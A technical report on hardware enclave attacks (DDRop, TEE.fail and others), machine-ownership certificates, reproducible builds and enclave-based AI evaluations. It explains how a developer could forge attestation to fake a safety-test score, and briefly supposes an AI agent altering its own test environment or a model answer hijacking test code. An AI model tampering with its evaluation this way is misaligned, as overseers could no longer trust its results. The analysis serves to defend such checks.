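"Partial" confidentiality means the encryption protects data from someone who sees the ciphertext once, for example by stealing a memory module, but not from someone who watches it change. Intel claims that both modes provide all these protections against attackers who use only software.

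Programmers can make the attacker's dictionary less useful by mixing fresh random data into a sensitive block at every write. If half of each block is random, the same value will almost never produce the same ciphertext twice, but the data takes up twice the storage. Intel warns that adding randomness only once just makes the dictionary larger. Fresh randomness also doesn't prevent replay, because the old block is still valid.

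### Five attacks

| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | Platforms | Did the researchers forge attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, 2024 | Modules whose stored size an attacker can change | Under $10 | AMD SEV | Yes |
| Battering RAM, September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes on AMD; on Intel, the attack can expose attestation keys |
| WireTap, October 2025 | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Intel SGX | Yes, with an extracted key |
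| TEE.fail, October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes on Intel; not shown on AMD |
| DDRop, September 2026 | DDR5 | $159 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Yes on Intel TDX; not reported on AMD |

DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory. The newest confidential VMs run on DDR5, so an attack that works only on DDR4 does not affect them.

BadRAM exploited the description that a memory module stores of itself, including its size, which the processor relied on. The researchers made a module report a larger size than it had, without needing an interposer. This gave one piece of memory two addresses, and the processor protected only one of them. ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data* quotes the researchers as saying they faked attestation reports and inserted backdoors into protected VMs.

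Intel and AMD responded with software fixes, according to KU Leuven's announcement of Battering RAM, the same team's next attack. Firmware can check at start-up whether two addresses lead to the same memory. Battering RAM defeated this check because its interposer leaves the memory layout unchanged during start-up and alters it later. The vendors had assumed that a layout that was sound at start-up would remain so. According to Keysight (2025), Battering RAM let the researchers freely read and write SGX enclave memory and falsify attestation for SEV-SNP VMs.

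WireTap and TEE.fail only observe traffic on the memory bus. They exploit Intel's deterministic memory encryption, which lets an attacker build a dictionary matching ciphertexts to known data, and they disproved the assumption that nobody could watch ciphertext change on a working server. DDRop alters the contents of memory, as Battering RAM does, but it works on DDR5, whose redesigned commands block the older attack. It drops selected writes, so old data stays in place and the processor later accepts it as current. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, compare this to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers, in which the old line still reads perfectly well if someone prevents a new one from being written.

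### What the attacks achieved on Intel

TEE.fail's most serious result is the theft of a PCK, the key that certifies a machine's attestation key. An Intel enclave keeps the PCK in ordinary encrypted memory while using it, and the researchers recovered the key by observing a single signing operation.

One signature is enough because of how ECDSA signatures work. The signer chooses a new secret number k for each one and computes

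s = (h + r·d) / k mod q

where d is the private key and h is a hash of the message. The values s, r, h and q are public, so anyone who learns k can solve for d. Programmers know this and write signing code whose timing doesn't depend on k. But k still affects which stored values the code reads, and with deterministic encryption an observer can recognise those values by their ciphertexts.

With the PCK, Chuang and colleagues could certify their own attestation key and use it on any computer to sign arbitrary SGX or TDX evidence. The stolen PCK came from a machine with the status "UpToDate", so even a verifier that required every patch would have accepted the forged evidence.

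The earlier SGX key leaks also produced forged quotes from fully patched machines. Intel could eventually stop those leaks with new microcode and new keys, but it cannot stop this attack that way. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption engine. If Intel replaced the keys, an owner with an interposer could extract the new ones in the same way. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the affected processors are its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6.

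Protecting the PCK better would only partly help. To show this, Chuang and colleagues returned to Secret Network, the blockchain that had lost its consensus seed through an SGX flaw in 2022. Without attacking Intel's enclaves, they extracted a private key directly from Secret's own enclave, which again gave them the network's master key. They also attacked BuilderNet, a service that assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum inside TDX. BuilderNet's operators are not supposed to be able to see the transactions or profit from them, but a dishonest operator could do both without detection. A developer that runs an AI evaluation on its own servers is in a similar position to such an operator.

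DDRop forges evidence without stealing a key. The TDX module writes the launch measurement of each confidential VM into a control structure in encrypted memory and reads it back whenever the VM requests evidence. De Meulemeester and colleagues started a VM with software of their choice, then replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate VM. The module reported the false value, and the evidence passed verification. The attack worked in both of Intel's memory modes. Cryptographic integrity stops tampering between VMs with different keys, but here the attacker alters the record of their own VM, under its own key.

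In an evaluation, the developer could run altered test code and still obtain a quote with the approved measurement, signed by the expected machine at the current patch level. Checking the runtime registers as well would not help the verifier, because the VM's own firmware makes the first entries in them. A developer who can falsify the launch measurement can use firmware that records the expected hashes regardless of what it loads.

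The same team also attacked a VM belonging to someone else, by switching on its debug mode. This worked only in Intel's default mode. The attacker can't write a chosen value there, because the victim's memory uses a different key, so the overwritten settings decrypt to random noise. Each attempt has a 50% chance of setting the debug bit, and if attempts are independent, the chance of success within n attempts is

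1 − (1/2)^n

or about 97% after five. The host can then copy the VM's memory in readable form and restore the original settings, leaving the VM's attestation status unchanged. For a regulator, the danger here is to secrets, such as unpublished test questions, more than to the measurement.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the DDRop team's claim that theirs was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier attacks only read data. DDRop may also be harder to detect because it runs at the memory's full speed. The TEE.fail equipment had to slow the memory down, which an alert data centre operator might have noticed.

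### What the attacks achieved on AMD

AMD's attestation key is harder to reach from the memory bus because the security processor derives it and signs with it inside the chip. SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory during use. None of the five attacks extracted an AMD attestation key.

An attacker can falsify an attestation report by changing the stored measurement that the security processor copies into it, as the ETH Zurich attacks showed. BadRAM and Battering RAM both let attackers falsify AMD attestation. AMD rated BadRAM medium severity and fixed it, but has no fix for Battering RAM.

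The results on DDR5 are narrower. AMD's Zen 5 server processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading a VM's encrypted memory and comparing values over time, but it doesn't hide what travels along the bus. Chuang and colleagues used this gap to extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, inside a confidential VM, but they did not forge an AMD attestation report. De Meulemeester and colleagues say DDRop can interfere with protected VMs on AMD, though they report forged evidence only for TDX.

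TEE.fail made the attestation evidence itself untrustworthy on Intel, while on AMD it exposed keys belonging to the software inside the VM. A news account quoted by Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, conflates these results when it concludes that after the attack, which takes about three minutes, technology from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA can't be trusted.

The AMD result is still bad for an evaluation because, if the test code holds a TLS key, the developer can extract it and carry out the relay attacks that depend on a leaked key. These two teams did not forge an AMD report on DDR5, but that is a weak reason to prefer AMD. SEV-SNP has no more protection against replay than TDX does, and *Mior* (2026), published in the same month as DDRop, describes how to forge valid SEV-SNP reports with software alone.

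### Outside the threat model

Neither AMD nor Intel treats the interposer attacks as flaws in its products. In its bulletin on Battering RAM, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD placed the attack outside SEV-SNP's published threat model and promised no mitigation. It responded the same way to TEE.fail four weeks later. In a statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel (2025) said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public record of a vulnerability, because its encryption offers limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers. Intel pointed out that it had published this limit in 2021.

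That defence is partly fair. Intel disclosed the limit in a table. The stronger protection on PCs noticeably slowed them, and Intel has since discontinued it, partly for that reason. A cloud company also has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect, so the remaining risk is small for most customers.

The researchers answer that vendors and cloud companies sell confidential computing as protection from the host. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that it is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider". They add that DDRop needs only one brief visit to the server and then runs entirely in software. They list people who might make that visit, including a rogue technician, someone who tampers with the server during delivery, and an official with legal power to demand access. Chuang and colleagues observe that many blockchain services accept any machine with a trusted attestation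 status, wherever it is. These services have no data centre to rely on, and their machines may well be in the homes of the people they are trying to guard against.

Rezabek and colleagues point out that vendors do consider some physical attacks, since memory encryption protects against someone who removes a memory module and reads it later. Vendors exclude active tampering with a running machine and rely on the data centre to prevent it. But the attestation evidence doesn't show whether the machine is in a data centre that does this, so a verifier can't tell whether the vendor's guarantee applies.

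For an AI evaluation on hardware that the developer owns, the researchers' position is the relevant one, because the attacker whom Intel and AMD exclude is the party that the regulator is checking. The regulator doesn't need to decide who is right about marketing, since the vendors state in their own documents that they promise no integrity against the person who holds the machine. That would be reason enough to distrust the evidence even if nobody had ever built an interposer. The published attacks also show that an attack costs very little compared with the value of a good score on an important safety test.

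A patch won't fix deterministic encryption, because it is built into the hardware. AMD did repair the physical attack on its security processor that it disclosed in August 2026, which it also called out of scope, but that attack could be fixed in firmware. Intel responded to Battering RAM in October 2025 by recommending the cryptographic integrity mode as additional protection. Less than a year later, DDRop forged a launch measurement with that mode switched on. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for robust hardware, and most recent work on repairs therefore tries to establish who has possession of the machine.

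### Certifying who holds a machine

In its statement on the DDR4 attacks, Intel told relying parties to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected, and suggested that owners show which machines they control. Engineers have since developed several ways to do this, all of which extend the third-party certificate from Parno's list of repairs for the cuckoo attack.

TEE Anchor is the simplest. An organisation reads the chip ID of each of its machines from data that the vendor has signed, then issues a certificate containing that ID. The verifier checks the evidence in the usual way and accepts the machine if

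chip ID in the evidence = chip ID in the organisation's certificate

and the organisation hasn't revoked the certificate. Sakurai used the chip ID instead of the attestation key because the key changes with each security update, and the organisation would have to issue new certificates every time.

Suppose the developer claims to have run the evaluation at a neutral cloud company but ran it on a server in its own basement, with an interposer attached. Ordinary attestation would pass. With TEE Anchor, the regulator rejects the evidence because the basement server's chip ID matches none of the cloud company's certificates. Copying one of those certificates doesn't help the developer, because it is for a different chip. Nor does stealing a key from the basement server, because the vendor's certificate ties that key to the same server's chip ID.

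The check is fast, adding 5.2 milliseconds to verification on TDX and 5.5 on SGX. That was 36% of the normal time on TDX but 4.5% on SGX, where the verifier already had to contact Microsoft's online service. One tool handles SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA, although Sakurai had to test CCA in an emulator because no production hardware existed.

AMD has its own version, the versioned loaded endorsement key (VLEK). A cloud company registered with AMD requests a key for a particular machine and patch level. AMD derives the key from a seed it keeps for that company, and the machine signs its reports with the VLEK instead of the key derived from the chip. The certificate therefore names the cloud company. Sakurai notes that AMD appears to intend VLEKs only for cloud providers, and they work only with SEV-SNP.

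Intel's platform ownership endorsements are closer to TEE Anchor, and any owner can use them. The draft *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines one as a signed statement, in the IETF's CoRIM format, that a particular Intel platform belongs to a named owner. The owner or someone acting for the owner signs the statement, rather than Intel. When the platform identifier in the statement matches the one in the evidence, the verifier adds the owner's name to its conclusions.

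The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement, only the certificates behind its signature. Unless those are revoked, an endorsement lasts until it expires, which Intel's tool sets at five years unless the issuer chooses a shorter period. A server can change hands several times in that period. Bronk and colleagues recommend short periods and a factory reset when ownership changes. The reset gives the platform a new identifier, so the old endorsement no longer applies to it, but the seller or buyer has to remember to do it. TEE Anchor handles this better because the organisation can put a machine on a revocation list the day it is sold, without waiting for Intel or AMD.

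Data Center Execution Assurance, the design by Rezabek and colleagues, combines the processor's evidence with evidence from a TPM that the cloud company has certified, and checks that the two describe the same software on the same machine. It doesn't rely on a list of chips. In its bare-metal version, where the customer rents a whole server, it also verifies the hypervisor, which none of the other repairs does. Adding a TPM makes the system more complex and introduces the TPM's own weaknesses. Sakurai cites about 300 milliseconds for evidence from a virtual TPM and 550 for a physical one. The design needs measurement registers that software can extend at run time, so Rezabek and colleagues built it on TDX and could not yet apply it to SEV-SNP.

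| Repair | Who vouches for the machine | Works with | How the verifier ties it to the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLEK | AMD, for a registered cloud company | SEV-SNP | The key that signs the report |
| Platform ownership endorsement | The owner or its agent | SGX, TDX | Intel's platform identifier |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company, through its TPM certificates | TDX so far | Matching TPM and processor measurements |
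| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, CCA in emulation | Chip ID |

Sakurai also argues that TEE Anchor protects attested TLS connections. This is convincing for diversion attacks, since the client will no longer accept a genuine machine that belongs to a stranger. It is less convincing for relay attacks, because Sakurai assumes that a connection's private key can leak only through a physical attack, and the research on relay attacks described other ways it can leak.

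### When the operator is the suspect

Each of these certificates shows who has the machine, but the verifier still has to decide whether that party would attack it. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly treat the data centre as a disinterested third party, arguing that a cloud company caught tampering with its own servers would lose far more in reputation and business than it could gain. Sakurai excludes attackers who have physical access to the organisation's own machines, and makes the organisation responsible for its security and its suppliers. Bronk and colleagues warn that an endorsement is "only as trustworthy as" its signer.

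A developer that owns the servers on which it runs the evaluation can set up a TEE Anchor certificate authority in an afternoon and certify every chip it has. It can sign ownership endorsements for its Intel machines and, if it runs its own data centre, issue the TPM certificates. If it also sells cloud computing and has registered with AMD, it can get VLEKs. These documents would all be genuine and would correctly state that the machine belongs to the developer. The developer could then attach a DDRop interposer and produce a false measurement from a chip on the approved list, and the chip ID would still match.

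The certificates are useful when the host has no stake in the score. If the regulator requires the test to run at a named cloud company that neither develops the model nor invests in the developer, any of the four certificates can show that the developer complied. The regulator still has to trust that company's guards and technicians, but that is easier than trusting the developer. This arrangement may be hard to set up, since several of the largest cloud companies develop AI models or own shares in companies that do.

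Intel's format also allows someone other than the owner to sign an endorsement. An inspector appointed by the regulator could examine a developer's servers and sign for them. Under the draft, the relying party decides which signers to accept, so the regulator could refuse any endorsement signed by the developer. The Proof of Cloud Alliance already does something similar for blockchain services. Its members keep a shared registry of chip IDs and physical locations, and a majority must approve each new entry. Sakurai says their evidence includes visits by members and tamper-evident radio tags, and regards it as costly compared with a certificate that an organisation issues by itself.

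A regulator that pays for an inspection gets the independence that the cheaper certificates lack. But the inspection proves only that the server was untouched on the day of the visit. An interposer takes minutes to install, so the inspector would have to keep the machine under seal or observation until the evaluation ends.

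## Knowing what software a measurement stands for

Even if an inspector has sealed the server and every signature in its evidence is correct, the regulator still needs to know what program the measurement stands for. The measurement is a hash, which on an AMD machine is 96 hexadecimal digits long, and nobody can work backwards from it to the program. Someone therefore has to read a program, calculate its measurement and compare the result with the one in the evidence.

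People read source code, but the processor measures compiled files. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files, because build tools may record the date or the name of the folder they ran in, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. A build is reproducible if the same source and tools produce identical files every time, on any computer.

### One image, from source code to measurement

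Secret Network, the blockchain that twice lost its master key to researchers, now also offers a confidential VM image for AMD and Intel processors, with instructions for rebuilding it. An outsider can check such an image in four steps:

1. Download the source code of the release, here version 0.0.25, and read it.
2. Build it with exactly the tools, settings and outside packages that the developers used.
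3. Run a measurement tool on the resulting files. It repeats the calculation that the processor makes at launch.
4. Compare the result with the published measurement, and later with the one in a machine's evidence.

Wilde and colleagues rebuilt this image for a study published in September 2026. The AMD measurement matched. On Intel, the launch measurement and one of the four runtime registers matched, but the other three did not. The researchers doubt the tool caused the mismatch, because they had run the same command on their own build and on the released one. The developers never replied to them. A regulator in this position could not confirm both the kernel and the applications, because Intel's design records them in separate registers and only one runtime register matched.

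A successful match shows that the image came from this source and these tools, but not that the tools can be trusted. If a widely used compiler inserts a backdoor, everyone who rebuilds the image with it gets the same backdoor and the same measurement.

### Ten projects out of 115

Few developers make this check possible. Wilde and colleagues started with 232 projects from a GitHub list of open-source SGX software and 35 products from the Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces. They kept active projects whose code runs in an enclave or becomes part of one, and dropped products that customers had to contact the seller to buy.

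| Stage | Projects |
|---|---|
| In the final sample | 115 |
| Published both source code and something to compare it with | 27 |
| Compiled without the developers' help | 25 |
| Matched, using public instructions alone | 7 |
| Matched after the developers supplied missing details | 3 more |

The overall success rate of 8.7% slightly understates the rate for commercial software, because the sample included 31 academic projects, many of them probably prototypes, and none of those could be matched. Among the other 84, the rate was 12%. The samples are small for the confidential VMs that an AI evaluation would probably use. Among non-academic projects, four of the 14 using SEV-SNP could be matched, and none of the three using TDX.

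Build tools made a clearer difference. Three of the seven non-academic projects that used Bazel, Nix or Yocto matched, compared with three of 57 that specified no build system. These tools make developers lock each input to an exact version. But teams that already care about reproducibility are more likely to choose them, so the tools may explain less of the difference than the figures suggest.

Wilde and colleagues learned from developers why nine builds had not matched at first:

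| Project | Obstacle | Matched in the end? |
|---|---|---|
| CCF, Microsoft's framework, SGX version | The build recorded a folder name from Microsoft's own build system | Yes |
| Gramine | The instructions named Ubuntu 22.04, but the release came from Debian 11 | Yes |
| MarbleRun | Unpublished build settings | Yes |
| Secret Network, SGX version | The developers sign the enclave with a key they keep secret | No |
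| MongoDB-SGX and Nginx-SGX | Every build creates a new certificate, which changes the measurement | No |
| Safeheron Arweave and SGXSSE | A required package is no longer available | No |
| Ternoa | The developers themselves no longer know all the packages involved | No |

The cause is unknown for another 11 projects, because the developers did not respond and a hash does not show which byte differs. The researchers examined two of them by hand. Changing the time, folder and file system did not affect MobileCoin's build. The Mystikos build depended on the folder, but restoring the original folder name did not produce a match.

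They also interviewed 12 maintainers of SGX projects, half of them academics. Five called reproducibility essential for security, yet eight gave it little or no priority in their own projects. Only one prioritised it to the point of holding back a release that couldn't be reproduced. Another said that companies "know this is a problem, but they don't care about this". Customers provide little pressure. The maintainer who did prioritise reproducibility said customers think it is important until they learn what checking it involves, and then settle for a checkbox.

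One team needed five to six weeks of a full-time employee's work to make its build reproducible. That is a modest amount of work for a test image that an auditor will use many times, and a regulator can require a reproducible build even where ordinary customers don't. The match for Secret Network's AMD image suggests that reproducible builds are feasible for confidential VMs, although one interviewee thought these contain too much software.

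### Attesting the compiler

A developer who can't make a build reproducible could run the compiler in an enclave. Wilde and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Hugenroth and colleagues for such attestable builds. The enclave checks the source code it receives, compiles it and produces evidence about the output. In simplified form, the hardware signs

( measurement of the build environment, H(source), H(compiled files) )

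Nobody has to repeat the build, so a timestamp in the compiled files does no harm.

Someone who accepts an attested build has to trust more than someone who rebuilds the image, who relies only on their own computer and the build tools. They must also trust the chip vendor and whoever has physical possession of the build server. The verifier also needs a reference value for the build environment's own measurement. This is only partly circular, because one environment can compile thousands of projects and is therefore worth making reproducible. However, anyone who stole an attestation key could certify any program as the product of any source code.

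For an AI evaluation, the auditor, not the developer, should run the build, preferably on a different vendor's hardware from the test. If the build and the test used the same vendor's hardware, one broken chip design could undermine both the evidence about the image and the evidence about the run.

### Signed values and public logs

Most verifiers will never rebuild the software and will accept a reference value that someone else has signed. The signature identifies the supplier, but the supplier can also sign the measurement of a backdoored image and use it against a single customer, and nobody else would see that signature.

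A transparency log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list that the operator can add entries to but shouldn't be able to remove them from, and verifiers reject any measurement that isn't on it. Many logs use a Merkle tree, in which the operator hashes entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one value is left, which it signs. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million takes about 20 hashes, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. If the operator changes an old entry, the final value changes too.

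If someone runs a malicious image, a log leaves a record that researchers can find if they look and can get hold of the image. The log doesn't stop the image from running. In an AI evaluation, the regulator still needs the auditor's reference value, and can use the log to make sure that everyone sees the same one.

### After the launch measurement

Even a perfectly understood launch measurement leaves out the settings, model weights and answers that reach the test code later.

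Software can hash later files as they arrive, but this can fail if it reads a file twice. Suppose the test code hashes the model weights on a disk that the developer controls, then reads them again to load the model. The disk can supply the approved weights the first time and different ones the second. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The test code can avoid it by copying the weights into protected memory, then hashing and using only that copy. If a disk is too large to copy, the test code can store a Merkle tree of the disk's blocks and check each block whenever it reads one.

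The runtime registers on Intel and Arm machines can record files loaded later, but they can't show that a program misbehaved after loading. If a carefully constructed model answer exploits a bug in the test code and takes control of it, the files on disk and the registers all stay the same. An AI agent could also alter its own test environment without loading anything new.

Control-flow attestation tries to detect a takeover by recording the path a program takes through its instructions. At each jump, trusted code or hardware adds the destination to a running hash, much as a TPM extends a PCR.

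A hijacked program usually jumps somewhere that the original never would, which changes the final hash. But the hash also varies between legitimate runs. If the test code takes one branch for a correct answer and another for a wrong one, a test of 100 questions has 2^100 legitimate paths, or about 10^30, so the verifier can't keep a list of acceptable hashes. It needs the full record of jumps, which it can compare with a map of the program. At a billion jumps a second and 8 bytes each, that record would grow by 8 gigabytes a second. Recording every jump also slows the program down, and a record of the processor's jumps doesn't cover the calculations on a GPU, where most of a model's work happens.

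Some attacks don't change the program's execution path. If a developer uses a memory interposer to restore an old count of wrong answers, the test code follows the same instructions but with a false number. Control-flow attestation could be useful for a small program that marks answers, but it is a poor fit for the whole evaluation. Keeping that program small and closing its inputs to the host seems a better use of effort.

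### How WhatsApp's images reach the log

WhatsApp's Private Processing, the service that summarises messages, shows how these methods fit together in a large deployment. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company updated in October 2026, describes a chain in which each part checks the next:

launch measurement → initial files → main disk → containers, models and prompts

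The launch measurement covers the initial files, which contain the expected hash of the main disk. Software on that disk checks everything that loads later. AMD's SEV-SNP has no runtime registers, so this software collects the log entries for the later files and puts a hash of the collection into the part of the AMD report that the caller fills in. Each container loads only once, at start-up, so Meta has to restart the VM to change it. Meta chose this rule to avoid time-of-check problems.

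Before releasing an image, Meta sends its hash to Cloudflare, which adds it to a log and returns a signed, timestamped entry. The log has separate sections, called namespaces, for base images, containers, models, prompts and other files. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Security and Privacy Assessment*, an audit by the security firm NCC Group, that the phone app accepts a measurement if it comes with a valid entry signed by Cloudflare, rather than checking it against a list of acceptable measurements. The app also checks that the entry belongs to the right namespace, has not expired and is not on a revocation list, which Meta publishes every three hours.

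Cloudflare's signature confirms only that Cloudflare has recorded the image; nobody need have examined it. Meta promises to release the program files to eligible researchers, but keeps models and prompts private. It may delay a release, typically by up to 90 days, if an image contains a security fix that a supplier has not yet made public. Base images expire after three weeks, so a delayed one could go out of use before an outsider has seen it.

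The log is also weaker than a Merkle tree. Its entries are numbered and signed, but Trail of Bits pointed out that nothing links one entry to the next. Cloudflare could show two researchers different hashes under the same number, and the researchers would have to compare every entry to notice. The auditors suggested hashing each entry together with the previous result, as a TPM does, so that two people with the same latest value would know they had the same history.

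Meta left this unresolved, arguing that an attack would require two companies to collude. But it said future versions would not depend on trusting a particular third party.

### What the auditors found

Both audits took place in the first half of 2025, before the service launched. Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on its review, not counting later checks of the fixes, and NCC Group spent 115 person-days. Trail of Bits reported 28 issues, of which Meta fully resolved 16 and partly resolved four. The eight it left open were all of low or informational severity. NCC Group reported 21 findings, of which Meta fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and had yet to fix one.

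Besides the unmeasured settings file and device tables, which Meta has since secured, several of Trail of Bits' findings concerned something that could change the service's behaviour while the evidence still passed:

| What nobody measured or checked | Severity | What could happen | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespace of a log entry | High | Clients accept a malicious image from a test log that nobody watches | Clients accept only trusted namespaces |
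| The GPU's evidence | High | A fake GPU records private messages | The VM checks the GPU before starting the main service |
| Age of a log entry | Informational | An old image with known flaws stays in use | Entries expire |
| Result of the check on models and prompts | Low | The service starts even though the check failed | A failed check stops the service from starting |
| Code hidden in model files | Informational | Loading a model runs the code | Uses software that can't load that file format |
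| Names of model and prompt files | Low | Files swap roles without changing the logged hash | Not fixed |

The severity ratings are not a reliable guide to what matters elsewhere. Trail of Bits rated the missing expiry dates as informational, but Bakos Lang and colleagues listed them among their three most notable findings. Meta also fixed another of the three, which let the host give the VM extra network connections through which private data might leak.

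The unfixed problem with file names would be serious in an AI evaluation. Meta hashes each file in a folder, sorts the hashes by file name and hashes the result, but leaves out the names themselves. These two folders therefore have the same hash:

| Contents | Name in the first folder | Name in the second folder |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | long.txt | ignored.txt |
| Prompt B | short.txt | long.txt |

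The service uses prompt A for long conversations with the first folder and prompt B with the second. Meta responded that private files can't contain code that the VM would run, and that its internal reviews make the attack less feasible. The first point addresses the worry about a takeover, but a different prompt can change a model's answers without any code. A developer could exploit the same gap to replace a tested model with another one in the same folder. Test code should hash the file names along with the contents. Trail of Bits recommended that Meta do this by packing each folder into a single archive.

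Reproducibility was one of the two high-severity issues that Meta only partly resolved. Trail of Bits described how a single engineer could have replaced the program that starts the VM with one that compared only 4 bytes of the kernel's 32-byte hash. The new image would have gone into the log and behaved normally in tests. The engineer could then have found a malicious file whose hash matched those 4 bytes after about four billion (2^32) attempts, which is feasible on ordinary computers.

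Meta responded with automated builds that record where each component came from, which makes such a change easier to catch inside the company. When the audit ended, outsiders still couldn't rebuild the complete image from source. Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that users have to trust Meta not to put malicious behaviour into the closed-source parts, and called for open code and reproducible builds throughout. Until then, a researcher who wants to rule out a backdoor has to search the compiled files, and Trail of Bits noted that changing a single instruction in them could be enough to create one.

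## AI evaluations inside enclaves, 2024–2026

WhatsApp's auditors were looking for ways to expose private messages, but closed code and unmeasured inputs cause the same problems in an AI evaluation. Few people have run an AI evaluation inside an enclave, and most of those who did wanted to protect secrets. An evaluator that sends its questions through a developer's ordinary online service reveals them to the developer, who may train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of the 31 models they examined. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but developers rarely hand over weights that were very expensive to produce. An enclave could keep the questions secret from the developer and the weights secret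 from the evaluator.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that existing secure auditing systems fall short of what is possible. The trials so far have been small.

### A rehearsal with public data

OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for working with other people's private data, ran an early trial in 2024 with staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the enclave as a container on Microsoft Azure, protected by AMD SEV-SNP and connected to an NVIDIA H100 GPU. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio stood in for the institute's confidential tests.

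Each side first uploaded a mock version of its asset, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher could write the evaluation code against the mocks, and both organisations then read and signed the code before the enclave received the real assets. The attestation evidence covered the firmware, the virtual machine and the application. Microsoft's and NVIDIA's online services checked it, so the participants relied on those two companies' verdicts as well as on AMD's processor. The participants also had no way to hide the model's architecture from the researcher, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would matter for an unreleased model.

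With everyone on one call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the assets, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run, which Trask and colleagues regard as the main finding. They describe evidence about the software but no signature over the result, so an outsider would have had to take the participants' word for the score.

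### The Attestable Audits protocol

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out to convince outsiders too. Their protocol has three stages, each in a fresh enclave:

1. **Preparation.** The developer may need a smaller copy of its model M that fits in the audit enclave. The enclave generates a key pair and publishes evidence that includes the public key. The developer checks the evidence, encrypts M so that only this enclave can read it, and uploads it. The enclave makes a quantised copy M_q, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and signs the hashes of both versions.
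2. **Audit.** The second enclave publishes a key in the same way. The developer uploads M_q, and the auditor uploads the test code and questions, all encrypted. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that hostile code in the model or the test can't interfere with the hashing. It produces one overall result R, and publishes R and the evidence in a transparency log.
3. **Use.** A third enclave fetches the earlier evidence from the log and loads the developer's model, but shuts down if the model's hash doesn't match. For each prompt p and answer x, it returns

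Sign( m, H(M), p, x, R )

so that the user can check which model answered and what it scored.

The paper's text and its pseudocode disagree about the second stage. According to the text, the audit evidence binds the model and the test to R. In the pseudocode, the enclave signs only

Sign( m, H(M_q), H(test code and questions) )

and publishes R separately. If someone built the system from the pseudocode, the host could replace a score of 71 with 91 and the signature would still be valid. Adding R to the signed data fixes this. Schnabl and colleagues also leave out protection against replay, though they mention that a real system would need it.

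They tested the design on AWS Nitro Enclaves with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, quantised to 4 bits per weight. They used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions; XSum, which asks for summaries; and ToxicChat, which includes attempts to provoke harmful answers. For comparison, they ran the quantised model on ordinary CPUs and the 16-bit version on a GPU:

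| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |
| Tokens (pieces of text) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |

The quantised model did about as badly outside the enclave, so the enclave doesn't explain the lower accuracy. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to lower numerical precision and a different input length limit. The toxicity rates of 2.4% and 2.6% are too close to tell apart, since they represent 12 and 13 toxic answers to 500 prompts.

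The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this figure compares the GPU with an ordinary CPU. The enclave cost more than twice as much as the CPU:

ordinary CPU: 2.61 / 0.12 ≈ 21.7

enclave: 5.80 / 0.12 ≈ 48

It was also about 110 times slower than the GPU, taking 15 hours instead of 8 minutes for 100,000 tokens. Most of the slowdown came from running the model on a CPU, which Nitro Enclaves required. The participants also had to trust AWS.

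### What GPU enclaves cost now

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version on GPUs with confidential computing might cut the overhead to about five times. Measurements published a year later showed far lower overhead. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026), published on the blog of the company Tinfoil, reports tests of Tinfoil's enclaves by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank. The tests ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, across eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues had listed the lack of multi-GPU support as a limit of the technology.

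Confidential computing slowed ordinary inference on GLM-5.1 by 6.7%. The overhead rose to 33.4% when Pour Demain attached vllm-lens, a tool from the UK institute, to examine the model's internal activity.

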